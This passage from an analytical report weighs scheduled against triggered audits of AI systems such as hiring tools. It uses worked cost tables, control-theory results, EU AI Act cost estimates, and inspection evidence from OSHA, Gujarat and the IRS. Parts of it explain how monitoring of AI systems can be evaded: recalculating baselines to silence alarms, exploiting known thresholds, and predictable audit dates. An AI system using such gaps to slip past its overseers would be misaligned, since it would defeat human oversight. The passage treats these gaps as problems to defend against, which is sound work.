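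The rules would also have to cover baselines, because a firm can loosen a threshold without changing the official limit of three standard deviations. If it recalculates the normal average from recent data after each fall in accuracy, the lower figure becomes the baseline and the chart triggers no alarm. As with small retrainings that add up, the remedy is to keep the figure from the last full audit as a second, fixed baseline.

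## What scheduled and triggered audits cost

The fourth premise has to be that triggered audits cost less than scheduled ones for the same protection, since any firm can spend less by doing fewer audits. The comparison should include the cost of the audits, of building and running the monitoring, and of investigating false alarms, as well as the harm a problem does before anyone discovers it.

The expense, staff time and harm fall on different people. New York City makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor of a hiring tool can commission one for its customers. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system pays for its assessment and most of the monitoring. False alarms take up the time of whoever runs the monitoring, and add an auditor's fee if someone calls one in. The harm falls mainly on rejected applicants, borrowers or patients, and the firm pays for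 it only if a court or regulator makes it do so or if it loses business.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An audit costs €50,000 and always finds the problem, which the firm repairs at once. One problem arises each year, at a random time, and does €50,000 of harm a month. Monitoring costs €40,000 a year, catches 80% of problems after one month and raises one false alarm a year. Every alarm triggers a full audit. A problem that monitoring misses lasts two years without scheduled audits, and six months on average with a yearly audit.

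With triggered audits alone, the monitoring catches eight of the ten problems over ten years, and these eight do harm for eight months in total. The other two last 24 months each, bringing the total to 56 months of harm, which costs €280,000 a year. The eight real alarms and ten false ones lead to 18 audits, which cost €90,000 a year, and the monitoring costs another €40,000 a year. The table gives yearly averages for this scheme and three others.

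| Scheme | Audits | Monitoring and audits | Harm before discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits | 1 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €350,000 |
| Triggers alone | 1.8 | €130,000 | €280,000 | €410,000 |
| Triggers with a yearly backstop | 2.8 | €180,000 | €100,000 | €280,000 |
| Quarterly audits | 4 | €200,000 | €75,000 | €275,000 |

Triggers alone find most problems within a month, but they prevent only slightly more harm than yearly audits because the two problems they miss account for 48 of the 56 months. Adding a backstop audit costs €50,000 a year and prevents €180,000 of harm.

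Triggers also don't save the firm money here. If it ignores harm to other people, the yearly audit is its cheapest option in the table. The triggered schemes require more audits because every alarm leads to one.

The firm could test the fourth premise directly by looking for a schedule that gives the same protection as triggers with a backstop. Three audits a year would find each problem after two months on average, so the harm would also be €100,000. The audits would cost €150,000, €30,000 less than the triggered scheme, so the premise is false on these figures.

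### What would change the order

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows when yearly audits become cheaper overall than triggers with a yearly backstop.

| Assumption | In the example | Yearly audits are cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per month | €50,000 | below €32,500 |
| Time between problems | 12 months | over 21 months |
| Share of problems the monitoring catches | 80% | below 45% |
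| Time until the alarm | 1 month | over about 3 months |
| False alarms a year | 1 | over 2.4 |
| Cost of monitoring a year | €40,000 | over €110,000 |
| Price of an audit | €50,000 | over about €89,000 |

A higher price per audit adds more to the cost of the triggered scheme with a backstop than to the cost of a yearly schedule, because the triggered scheme uses 2.8 audits a year. This may be surprising, since people often propose triggers as a way to avoid expensive audits. The triggered scheme would save on audits only if both problems and false alarms were rare, and then there would be less harm for the monitoring to prevent.

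Dropping the backstop is worthwhile only if the monitoring catches more than about 94% of problems, or if the problems it misses come to light in other ways within 11 months. Some do, because customers complain or a journalist investigates. Others, like the absence of over-55s from the Barcelona records, could go unnoticed for much longer.

The model also makes every scheme look better than it is by assuming that an audit always finds the problem. If each audit had only a 50% chance of finding it, the problem would last 18 months on average under yearly audits, and the yearly total would rise from €350,000 to €950,000. These figures still assume that each audit's chance of success is independent of earlier failures, but an auditor who repeats the same inadequate test every year may never find the problem.

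### What a cheap first check saves

In the example, the firm sends an auditor to every alarm, which few firms would do. If an engineer first spent €2,000 worth of time on each alarm and correctly dismissed the false ones, the checks would cost €3,600 a year, at 1.8 alarms a year, and avoid one €50,000 audit. The total for triggers with a backstop would fall from €280,000 to €233,600. That is €16,400 less than three audits a year would cost for the same protection, so the fourth premise would then be true.

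First checks save much more when there are many alarms. For the team with 30 metrics and about 28 false alarms a year, a full audit of every false alarm would cost €1.4 million a year, whereas first checks would cost €56,000.

But if the engineer wrongly dismisses one real alarm in ten, and the backstop audit later finds those problems, the yearly total rises to €249,600. A schedule of five audits every two years would allow the same amount of harm and cost €245,000. Alarm fatigue can therefore cancel out the savings on audits.

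### Why control engineers often prefer triggers

Control engineering, the field behind thermostats and autopilots, has a result more favourable to triggers. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) studies a controller meant to keep a randomly drifting quantity near a target. The controller corrects the quantity at fixed intervals under periodic sampling, but under event-based sampling it does so only when the quantity has moved a set distance from the target.

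Suppose the hiring tool's selection rate for women drifts at random. Its typical deviation is one percentage point after one month and two points after four months, because random drift grows with the square root of time. If the provider resets the rate every four months, the expected squared deviation grows steadily from 0 to 4 between resets and averages 2. If the provider instead resets the rate whenever it is two points off, resets still happen every four months on average, but the squared deviation averages 0.67.

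With the same number of resets, the event-based scheme is three times as good as the periodic one when both use instant resets. On a fixed schedule, some resets come when the rate has barely moved, and others come long after it has moved too far. Åström and Bernhardsson found an advantage of 4.7 times over a conventional periodic controller, but part of that came from the instant resets. The advantage was even larger for unstable systems with long intervals between samples. In an unstable system, deviations lead to larger deviations, as they might in a hiring tool that learns from its own past choices.

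However, this comparison counts only the resets. To act as soon as the rate is two points off, the provider has to know the rate at every moment, and the theory treats that knowledge as free. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a formula for the more realistic case of frequent checks at fixed times:

average squared deviation = d² × (1/6 + 5/6 × a/(a + d²))

Here d is the distance that leads to a reset and a is the time between checks. The figure in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.86 with four checks a month, and to 1.33 with one. Both are still better than 2, but checking four times a month requires about 16 measurements per reset. If a measurement cost as much as an audit, the firm would do better to audit on a schedule.

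*On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements of the same kind of drift, so noise doesn't necessarily invalidate it. Having many quantities to watch is a bigger problem. Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2017), in *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control*, proved that with n drifting quantities, the advantage of triggering over a fixed schedule is a factor between 1 + 2/n and 3. The low end applies when all the quantities drift equally fast and matter equally. With 30 such quantities, the factor is only 1.07, because the total deviation of many independently drifting quantities grows at a fairly steady pace, and a fixed schedule can therefore anticipate well when a reset is due.

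These results also concern average performance under random drift. In *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, Antunes and Hespanha (2023) proved a worst-case result for linear systems, under some technical assumptions. No event-triggered scheme can improve on the best periodic scheme's worst-case guarantee while also sampling less often on average. Their proof constructs a disturbance based on the scheme's own rules. The average results can therefore reassure an auditor who worries about random drift, but not one who worries that somebody will exploit the thresholds.

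### What bias audits cost

Bias Audit USA, an auditing firm, charges $1,950 for a New York City bias audit of one tool and $3,950 for two or three, according to *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026). Langley puts large firms' fees for complex work in the low-to-mid five figures, but this is a competitor's estimate, and Langley says that most auditors publish no prices. Langley also tells customers that the law requires a new audit after any significant change to a tool. The city's guidance contains no such rule, and the advice would bring auditors more business.

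Pandologic, which sells recruitment software, said an audit by the firm it used costs $20,000 to $75,000, according to SHRM's *AI Bias Audits Are Coming*. Besides calculating impact ratios, the auditors examined the models behind the product, picked out the ones that might introduce bias and recreated the ways customers used them. For example, they tested whether advertising a job in additional postcodes made the applicants more or less diverse.

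The difference in price affects which scheme to choose. If an audit in the worked example cost €2,000 and still found every problem, monthly audits would cost €24,000 and leave €25,000 of harm. The total of €49,000 is far less than that of any scheme in the table. But a cheap recalculation of impact ratios won't find every problem, and doing it monthly is hardly different from monitoring.

An analyst quoted by SHRM advises employers to commission an outside audit whenever an algorithm changes in any way. If the provider retrains a tool every month, those audits would cost $23,400 a year at Langley's price and $240,000 to $900,000 at Pandologic's.

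Besides the auditor's fee, an audit can require time to obtain data. In New York, the vendor often has the data the employer needs for its audit, and interviewees in *Auditing Work* said vendors' reluctance to share it was a major obstacle. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Such disputes delay any audit, but they do more harm to a triggered one, whose main advantage is speed. The employer can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on access when it buys the tool.

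A firm that pays for each audit also has a reason to want fewer alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a flat yearly fee that covers every alarm. The firm would then save nothing by suppressing an alarm, but the auditor would have a reason to investigate too quickly.

### European estimates

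The main cost estimates for the EU's AI Act come from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues carried out for the European Commission in late 2020. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, summarised some of the results in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Setting up a new quality management system, the documented procedures by which a firm controls its work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Only providers of high-risk AI that don't already have such a system would pay the full amount.

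CEPS was responding to another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, which had calculated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. That calculation apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to firms that weren't already meeting any of the requirements.

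The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the Commission's original estimate that providers of high-risk systems across the EU would spend at most €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance, plus about €100 million on verification. Verification would therefore account for between a sixth and a half of the total. These figures assume that technical standards are available. The Commission's staff estimated from a survey of companies that costs would be about 34% higher without them, though many respondents gave no figure.

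BSI, a British certification organisation, published its prices for assessments under the Act in *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2025). It would charge €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system, so the invented audit's €50,000 would pay for about 21 days. Reissuing a certificate would cost at least €1,088, so a new certificate after every monthly retraining would add about €13,000 a year in reissue fees alone. According to the price list, BSI is still working towards official designation, so nobody can buy these assessments from it yet.

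The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how much human work it involves. The Commission's staff value labour in information services at €40 an hour, so the €40,000 in the worked example would pay for 1,000 hours a year, about half a full-time job, with nothing left for software. Paying a reviewer to label 200 customer-service replies a week, at three minutes each, would use about €20,800 of that. By contrast, the encrypted fairness check at InfoJobs took less than an hour of computing.

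The Commission also proposed giving providers more freedom in how they monitor high-risk systems after release. Its staff calculated savings for a few of the proposed changes but had no reliable cost estimates for the rest, including this one.

None of these price lists and estimates includes the harm before discovery, which is the figure that matters most in the worked example, and none compares the full cost of scheduled and triggered audits for the same system. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a related criticism of the EU study, which calculated only the total cost of compliance, not how much of it firms would pass on to consumers or whether small firms would bear more than their share.

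### The burden on small firms

Costs that don't shrink with the size of the business are harder on small firms. The €71,400 yearly upkeep of a quality management system comes to €1,428 per employee in a firm of 50 people and about €14 in a firm of 5,000. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) lists the fixed costs of audits and the information needed to show compliance as known barriers for small and medium-sized businesses.

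The cost of the AI Act to small businesses is still disputed. The Center for Data Innovation said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this would be a "truly exceptional case", because the figure was a maximum for medical-device firms that had to build a quality management system from scratch. CEPS thought the Center had probably just added the highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the Act, puts the cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

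Audits cost the largest developers little compared with what they already spend. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with draft rules for general-purpose models, including outside evaluations, at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build such a model. Its assumptions were deliberately high, such as San Francisco salaries and a second evaluation after the first fails.

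The Commission has accepted that disproportionate costs could keep smaller companies out of the AI market, Pinsent Masons reports. One of its proposals would reduce paperwork for firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, saving each about €2,000 per high-risk system. Another would let all small and medium-sized firms use the simplified quality management system that the Act offered only to the very smallest. This would probably help more, because quality management is a much larger cost.

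Triggered audits could cost a small employer even more. If only 100 men and 100 women apply each month, a fair tool could set off three or four false alarms a year on its impact ratio. At €50,000 per audit, responding to them would cost about €180,000 a year. A large employer with thousands of applicants a month would have far fewer false alarms.

Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told CFO (2023) that smaller companies should make the vendor responsible for the audit because they "won't have enough data to do a real audit". Sharing an audit also reduces what each company pays. If 100 retailers split a $50,000 audit, each would pay $500. The vendor could share monitoring among them in the same way, but each retailer would still need its own check, since pooled results can hide a problem that affects only one retailer.

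Some firms may stop using the tools. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), which discusses recruitment AI in Japan, predicts this where an external audit costs more than the tool is worth. It also says auditors will turn down work if the fee is too low for their potential liability for discrimination claims. If a firm drops its tool, a recruiter reading CVs may treat applicants more or less fairly than the software did, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiter.

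## Whether signals lead auditors to the right cases

The fifth premise is that signals lead auditors to the right cases, even when the signals come from the audited firm. Few field trials compare triggered with routine audits of AI, so most of the evidence comes from safety and pollution inspectors and tax collectors, who have long had to choose whom to examine. Their target lists work much like a signal trigger, because a workplace becomes a candidate for inspection when its figure crosses a threshold.

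### Injury rates and workplace inspections

From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran an inspection programme based on injury rates. Each year it surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the 3,500 or so with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. Many local offices couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, so software chose at random which ones they would visit.

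Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections. The lottery selected 6,977 of the 16,141 list entries in their sample, which covers 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

The study's funder is more cautious. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the analysis the researchers had specified in advance showed a 4% fall at inspected workplaces, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate is conservative because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison group.

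Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of inspections and a better signal. The programme relied on one year's injury rate from two years earlier. According to the results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), choosing workplaces by their injuries over several past years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. Using machine-learning predictions of future injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and using predictions of where an inspection would help most would have averted 2.2 times as many.

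Most of the gain was therefore possible without machine learning. One year's injury rate is noisy, so a list based on it includes workplaces that had one bad year and have since recovered. The machine-learning model predicted the number of injuries rather than the rate, so part of its advantage probably came from sending inspectors to larger workplaces.

These multiples are calculations from past data, and OSHA didn't try out the new rules. Every workplace in the study was already on a target list, so the study shows that some signals are much better than others, but not how much better a signal is than choosing at random.

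### Targeted and random inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compares targeted with random inspections in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial's design, of the same title, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants, 481 of them chosen at random for extra inspections. Each of the 481 was to get one guaranteed inspection a year and a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average.

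The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the regulator chose itself. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They got this figure by fitting a model to the experiment's data, not by directly comparing two groups of plants.

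This is good evidence for the premise, because the regulator's choices were much better than chance even though its information about pollution was poor. However, its officials used their discretion and could draw on anything they knew about a plant. A fixed threshold in software might do worse with the same information.

### A signal aimed at the wrong target

A signal can predict what its designers intended and still send auditors to the wrong people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns to audit. They used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

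An important part of this gap arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS largely automates the choice of which claimants to audit, and its main programme for doing so is designed to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues simulated selection with that aim and then with the aim of finding the most unpaid tax of any kind, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

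| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the aim reversed the gap and raised the average underreported tax on the selected returns from $5,952 to $10,164. The claimants who owed the most were mainly people with undeclared business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so the simulation can't show exactly how they work, but selecting on predicted credit errors produced almost the same disparity as the real audits.

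Audits aimed at credits were cheaper. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The new aim would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, so the IRS would have to do fewer on a fixed budget. Expensive audits can still be worthwhile. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the lower half.

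An AI firm could make a similar choice without noticing. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool sets triggers for blank fields and slow responses, which an engineer can check in minutes, but none for suitable applicants whom the tool turns away. Every alarm might lead to a real fault, so the scheme would look accurate even though it missed the faults that matter most to applicants. The share of alarms that are genuine is therefore a poor measure of how well the triggers are chosen.

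### What carries over to AI

The lesson about noisy signals applies to AI, but averaging over several years often won't work because, as Facchini found, providers can withdraw a model within a year. A long average, such as the average error rate since deployment, is useful for finding persistently poor systems, but it can hide a fault introduced by the latest retraining.

OSHA and the IRS can also rank cases because they collect the same figures from everyone. AI regulators mostly can't, since each provider chooses its own metrics. New York's department couldn't have ranked employers by impact ratio because most had published none. To copy OSHA, a regulator would first have to require standard reports.

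The three studies are about choosing which of many sites or people to examine. Triggers inside an AI firm usually determine when to examine one system, and the studies provide much less evidence about that. The size of the benefits may not carry over to AI audits either. OSHA's inspectors look for known hazards, and the agency typically fines employers for violations. Under New York's law, an employer can leave a biased tool unchanged after the audit, so even perfect targeting might prevent little harm.

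### When the audited firm supplies the signal

OSHA's lists depended on employers' own injury reports. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) objected that using injury rates alone sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms and missed dangerous firms whose reports were inaccurate or whose workers had not yet suffered serious harm.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether many employers had adjusted their figures to avoid inspection by looking for an unusual number of reported injury rates just below the threshold for the target list. They found no such cluster. But OSHA checked a random sample of reports against employers' own injury records and imposed large fines for inaccurate reports. It also added some workplaces to the list for reporting very low rates or not replying. Employers would also have had trouble predicting the thresholds, because they usually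 changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years earlier.

AI firms often face fewer checks, since ETSI's scheme allows self-assessment and employers in New York choose and pay their own auditors.

Industrial plants in Gujarat also used to choose and pay their environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested an alternative. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treatment group and paid them from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

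The treatment made auditors' reports more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that the treated plants cut their emissions. The regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which supported the study. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the source of the auditors' pay or the repeated measurements.

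New York City could similarly collect a fixed fee from each employer that uses a hiring tool, assign an auditor at random from an approved list, and pay a second auditor to repeat a few audits each year. Repeating an audit would be easier than rechecking a chimney in one way, because the second auditor can run the same stored applications through the same version of the tool. It would be harder where the finding depends on judgement, since two honest auditors might disagree.

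Random assignment is less practical for the companies that build the most capable models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which a company's researchers must show that they understand work done largely by AI. An outside auditor would need technical expertise, access to internal code and a long introduction to the company's methods. A company can't provide that access and introduction to a new auditor every month, so the proposal relies on rotating auditors periodically instead of assigning them at random.

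### What random audits reveal about triggers

Auditors who examine only flagged systems never find out what the triggers miss, which is the selective labels problem again. The IRS addresses this by examining a random sample of returns almost line by line each year. These random audits made up only about 2% of audited returns for the 2014 tax year, but Elzayn and colleagues needed them to compare different ways of selecting returns. They used nearly 72,000 random audits from several years.

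A regulator could do the same with hiring tools. Suppose it oversees 1,000 tools. Alarms lead it to audit 100 of them, and it finds serious problems in 40. It then audits a random 60 of the other 900 and finds serious problems in six, or 10%. This suggests that about 90 of the 900 have serious problems, so the alarms led auditors to only 40 of the roughly 130 tools with serious problems, or 31%.

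In this example, the triggers are useful because a flagged tool is four times as likely as an unflagged one to have a problem, but they miss most of the problems. The estimate is rough: with six failures in 60 audits, the number of missed problems could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 185, so the triggers caught between 18% and 54% of all problems. The earlier cost comparison depended heavily on this share, which a firm that audits only after alarms cannot reliably estimate.

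Even a few random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share p of cases would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of cases would fail an audit, the probability that n audits find no failures is (1 − p)^n. When a quarter of cases would fail, 17 audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits as a modest quarterly budget and calculate how many would be needed at lower failure rates.

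| Share of cases that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

If 1% of cases are failures, auditors would have to check 459 random cases for a 99% chance of finding at least one. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find rare problems, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend relying more on warning signs for these. They would let auditors choose most cases by importance, novelty or signs of weak human review, while the rest would be selected at random. Auditors could drop a case they had picked themselves but would have to complete every random one, because skipping some would gradually turn the random sample into another targeted one.

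The formula assumes that every audit of a failing system finds the failure. If only half do, the chance that an audit finds a failure falls from 25% to 12.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one takes 35 audits instead of 17. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If 17 retailers use the same hiring tool, auditing all of them may reveal little more about the model than auditing one.

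A clean result from a few random audits can also miss a fairly common problem, even if it rules out a widespread one. If 17 random audits find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

### Whether the threat of an audit deters

Random audits can also discourage neglect. If audits happen only after an alarm, a provider that controls the signal largely controls its own chance of being audited. Suppose ignoring a fairness problem saves the provider €20,000 a year, and a regulator would fine it €300,000 if an audit found the problem. A 10% chance of a random audit each year makes the expected annual fine €30,000, which is more than the provider saves. Without random audits, even a much larger fine wouldn't deter a provider that is confident no alarm will go off.

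The evidence for this deterrent effect is mixed. Workplaces just above the threshold for OSHA's inspection list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the threshold had no fewer injuries the following year. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so many may not have known that they were more likely to be inspected. A regulator that wants random audits to deter should announce how likely an audit is, but not when it will happen.

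The kind of audit may matter too. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on taxpayers' later reporting, whereas cheaper audits by post sometimes reduced compliance. If AI firms react the same way, replacing an auditor's visit with an automated check could weaken deterrence even if the check were accurate.

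### When to hold the audits

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compared audit schedules in a simulation with 12 reporting rounds. In one test, a firm overstated a result by five percentage points in every round. An escalating schedule started with occasional audits and switched to auditing every round once an audit found a suspicious gap.

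| Schedule | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 |
| Periodic | 2.0 |
| Escalating | 4.0 |
| One-off | 5.0 |

These differences mostly reflect when each schedule held its first audit, because any audit would have detected such a large and constant overstatement. The periodic schedule would have matched or beaten the random one if its first audit had come a round or two earlier. Escalation was slow to detect the overstatement, but it left half as much exposure (total misstatement in unaudited rounds) as the periodic schedule because it used eight audits, twice as many. Audits also lost much of their value in the simulation if the firm knew the dates in advance. The simulation used invented data and had no costs or penalties, so it doesn't show which schedule is the best value or how real firms would behave.

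Unpredictable audit dates can delay detection, however. If audits happen completely at random, once a year on average, the average detection delay is 12 months, twice that of a fixed yearly audit, because some gaps between audits are very long. Holding one audit on a random date in each calendar year cuts the average delay to seven months. The firm would then know after each audit that there would not be another until January, but adding a small chance of a second audit in the same year would prevent this. The inspections in Gujarat followed a similar pattern, with one guaranteed visit early in the year and a chance of another in each later quarter.

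## What automated audits cannot establish about high-risk systems

The sixth premise is that automation can do the auditing that follows an alarm. Software can answer some of an auditor's questions. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes a health-data platform whose auditors wanted to know whether the system had checked users' consent when it collected their data, and which software libraries a study had used. If the platform keeps the right records, a program can answer both questions every day at almost no cost.

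Software can also compare version numbers, compute metrics and rerun a fixed set of tests, but for the retailer's hiring tool, each of these checks leaves a harder question unanswered.

| Subject | What software can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the impact ratio is at least 0.80 | Whether that ratio measures what the law forbids |
| Use | Whether the tool scores only the jobs listed in its documentation | Whether the scores predict performance well enough to justify rejecting people |
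| Human oversight | Whether a recruiter opened each application before rejecting it | Whether the recruiter would have noticed a wrong score |
| Remedy | Whether the ratio has risen above 0.80 again | Whether the people rejected in the meantime deserve a second look |

Many popular fairness tools have the US four-fifths rule built in, according to research that Waltersdorfer and colleagues cite, although the rule doesn't suit other countries. A Spanish retailer could keep its impact ratio above 0.80 all year and still lose a discrimination case, because EU courts don't apply a fixed ratio.

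There is some reason to doubt ETSI's assumption that people can interpret the relevant rules consistently and turn them into metrics for any type of AI system. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gave legal experts 120 invented extracts from technical documentation, each describing a high-risk system. Three experts rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one credit-scoring system, one expert gave a 1 and the other two gave a 5. Some of the experts were still students, and leaving out the harshest and the most lenient expert raises the figure to 0.786. Even so, a firm that turns such a rule into a metric has to pick one reading, and the software will then apply that reading every day.

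Human oversight is hard to measure from override rates alone. If recruiters overrule 2% of a hiring tool's recommendations, the tool may be nearly always right, or the recruiters may barely be checking them. An auditor could watch the recruiters work, or slip in invented applications with absurd scores and count how many they catch. Software could run the second test, but a person has to decide which scores are absurd and how many the recruiters should catch.

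A remedy can also pass the automated checks and still be inadequate. Suppose an audit confirms that the hiring tool's March retraining harmed women's chances, and the repaired model has a ratio of 0.85 in April. ETSI's next round of measurement would show a successful repair, but the women the tool wrongly rejected in March would still have no interview.

### Why automated checks need a human foundation

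Shea Brown, the head of the auditing firm BABL AI, argues in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026) that automated assurance isn't sufficient by itself. Monitoring software produces claims about an AI system, so someone has to verify that the software works. The software can't verify itself, and a second unverified system would need verification too. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem and argues that an independent person must ultimately examine the evidence at a particular time. He accepts APRA's criticism that a single audit goes out of date, but he doesn't accept that continuous monitoring can therefore replace audits, as some people conclude.

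ETSI's own specification supports much of this. Clause 5.1 makes the automated checks depend on stakeholders approving the method, and they must approve it again after significant changes. Clause 5.2 also requires the firm to have people who understand the law and can translate it into metrics, and to name someone responsible for each system's risks. APRA found that many internal audit teams lack the skills to audit AI systems, and Brown adds that a firm without those skills won't have the skills to design the monitoring that would replace the audit.

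Brown's firm sells the independent work that would be indispensable if the argument is right. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument does have two weak points. ETSI's clause requires approval by stakeholders, who can be anyone with an interest in the system, and under self-assessment the provider acts as its own auditor. The clause is therefore better evidence that people must be involved at the start than that those people must be independent.

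Someone also has to establish that human auditors are reliable, and the auditors paid by Gujarat's plants were not. Researchers discovered this by repeating the auditors' measurements. A firm can test monitoring software in a similar way, by feeding it cases with known faults. A person still has to decide what counts as a fault, but trust in the software then depends on test results as well as professional judgement.

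Advocates of automation can argue that this human work is smaller and less frequent than a full audit. Brown acknowledges that an independent party can finish it in weeks and needn't repeat it as often as the automated checks run. ETSI adds that firms can often reuse the logic from one system on similar ones.

How much this saves depends on how many tools can share the work and on which changes count as "significant". At BSI's rate of €2,390 a day, three weeks of one assessor's time would cost about €36,000, not far below the €50,000 for a full audit in the earlier worked example. Ten similar tools could share most of that €36,000. But if every monthly retraining of the hiring tool counted as a significant change, a year of approvals would cost about €430,000.

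### AI models as judges

Another AI model could do some of the judging. Firms already use language models to mark the output of other systems, and they often validate such a judge by how often it agrees with people. That percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If a reviewer marks 90% of a shop's customer-service replies as good, a judge that marks 90% as good at random will agree with the reviewer on about 82% of them.

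Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much a judge agrees with experts beyond what chance would produce. A judge that guesses at random has a kappa of 0, and a perfect one has a kappa of 1. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in about 541,000 judgments. On a popular set of chat answers, where experts had compared two answers to the same question, a judge that agreed with the experts 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of the gap is probably because the 85% figure excludes ties.

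The best judges did much better on tasks with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.875, while the weakest models agreed about 65% of the time. Performance on one kind of task did not reliably predict performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on the chat answers but 20th on the objective tasks, so a firm has to test a judge on cases like the firm's own.

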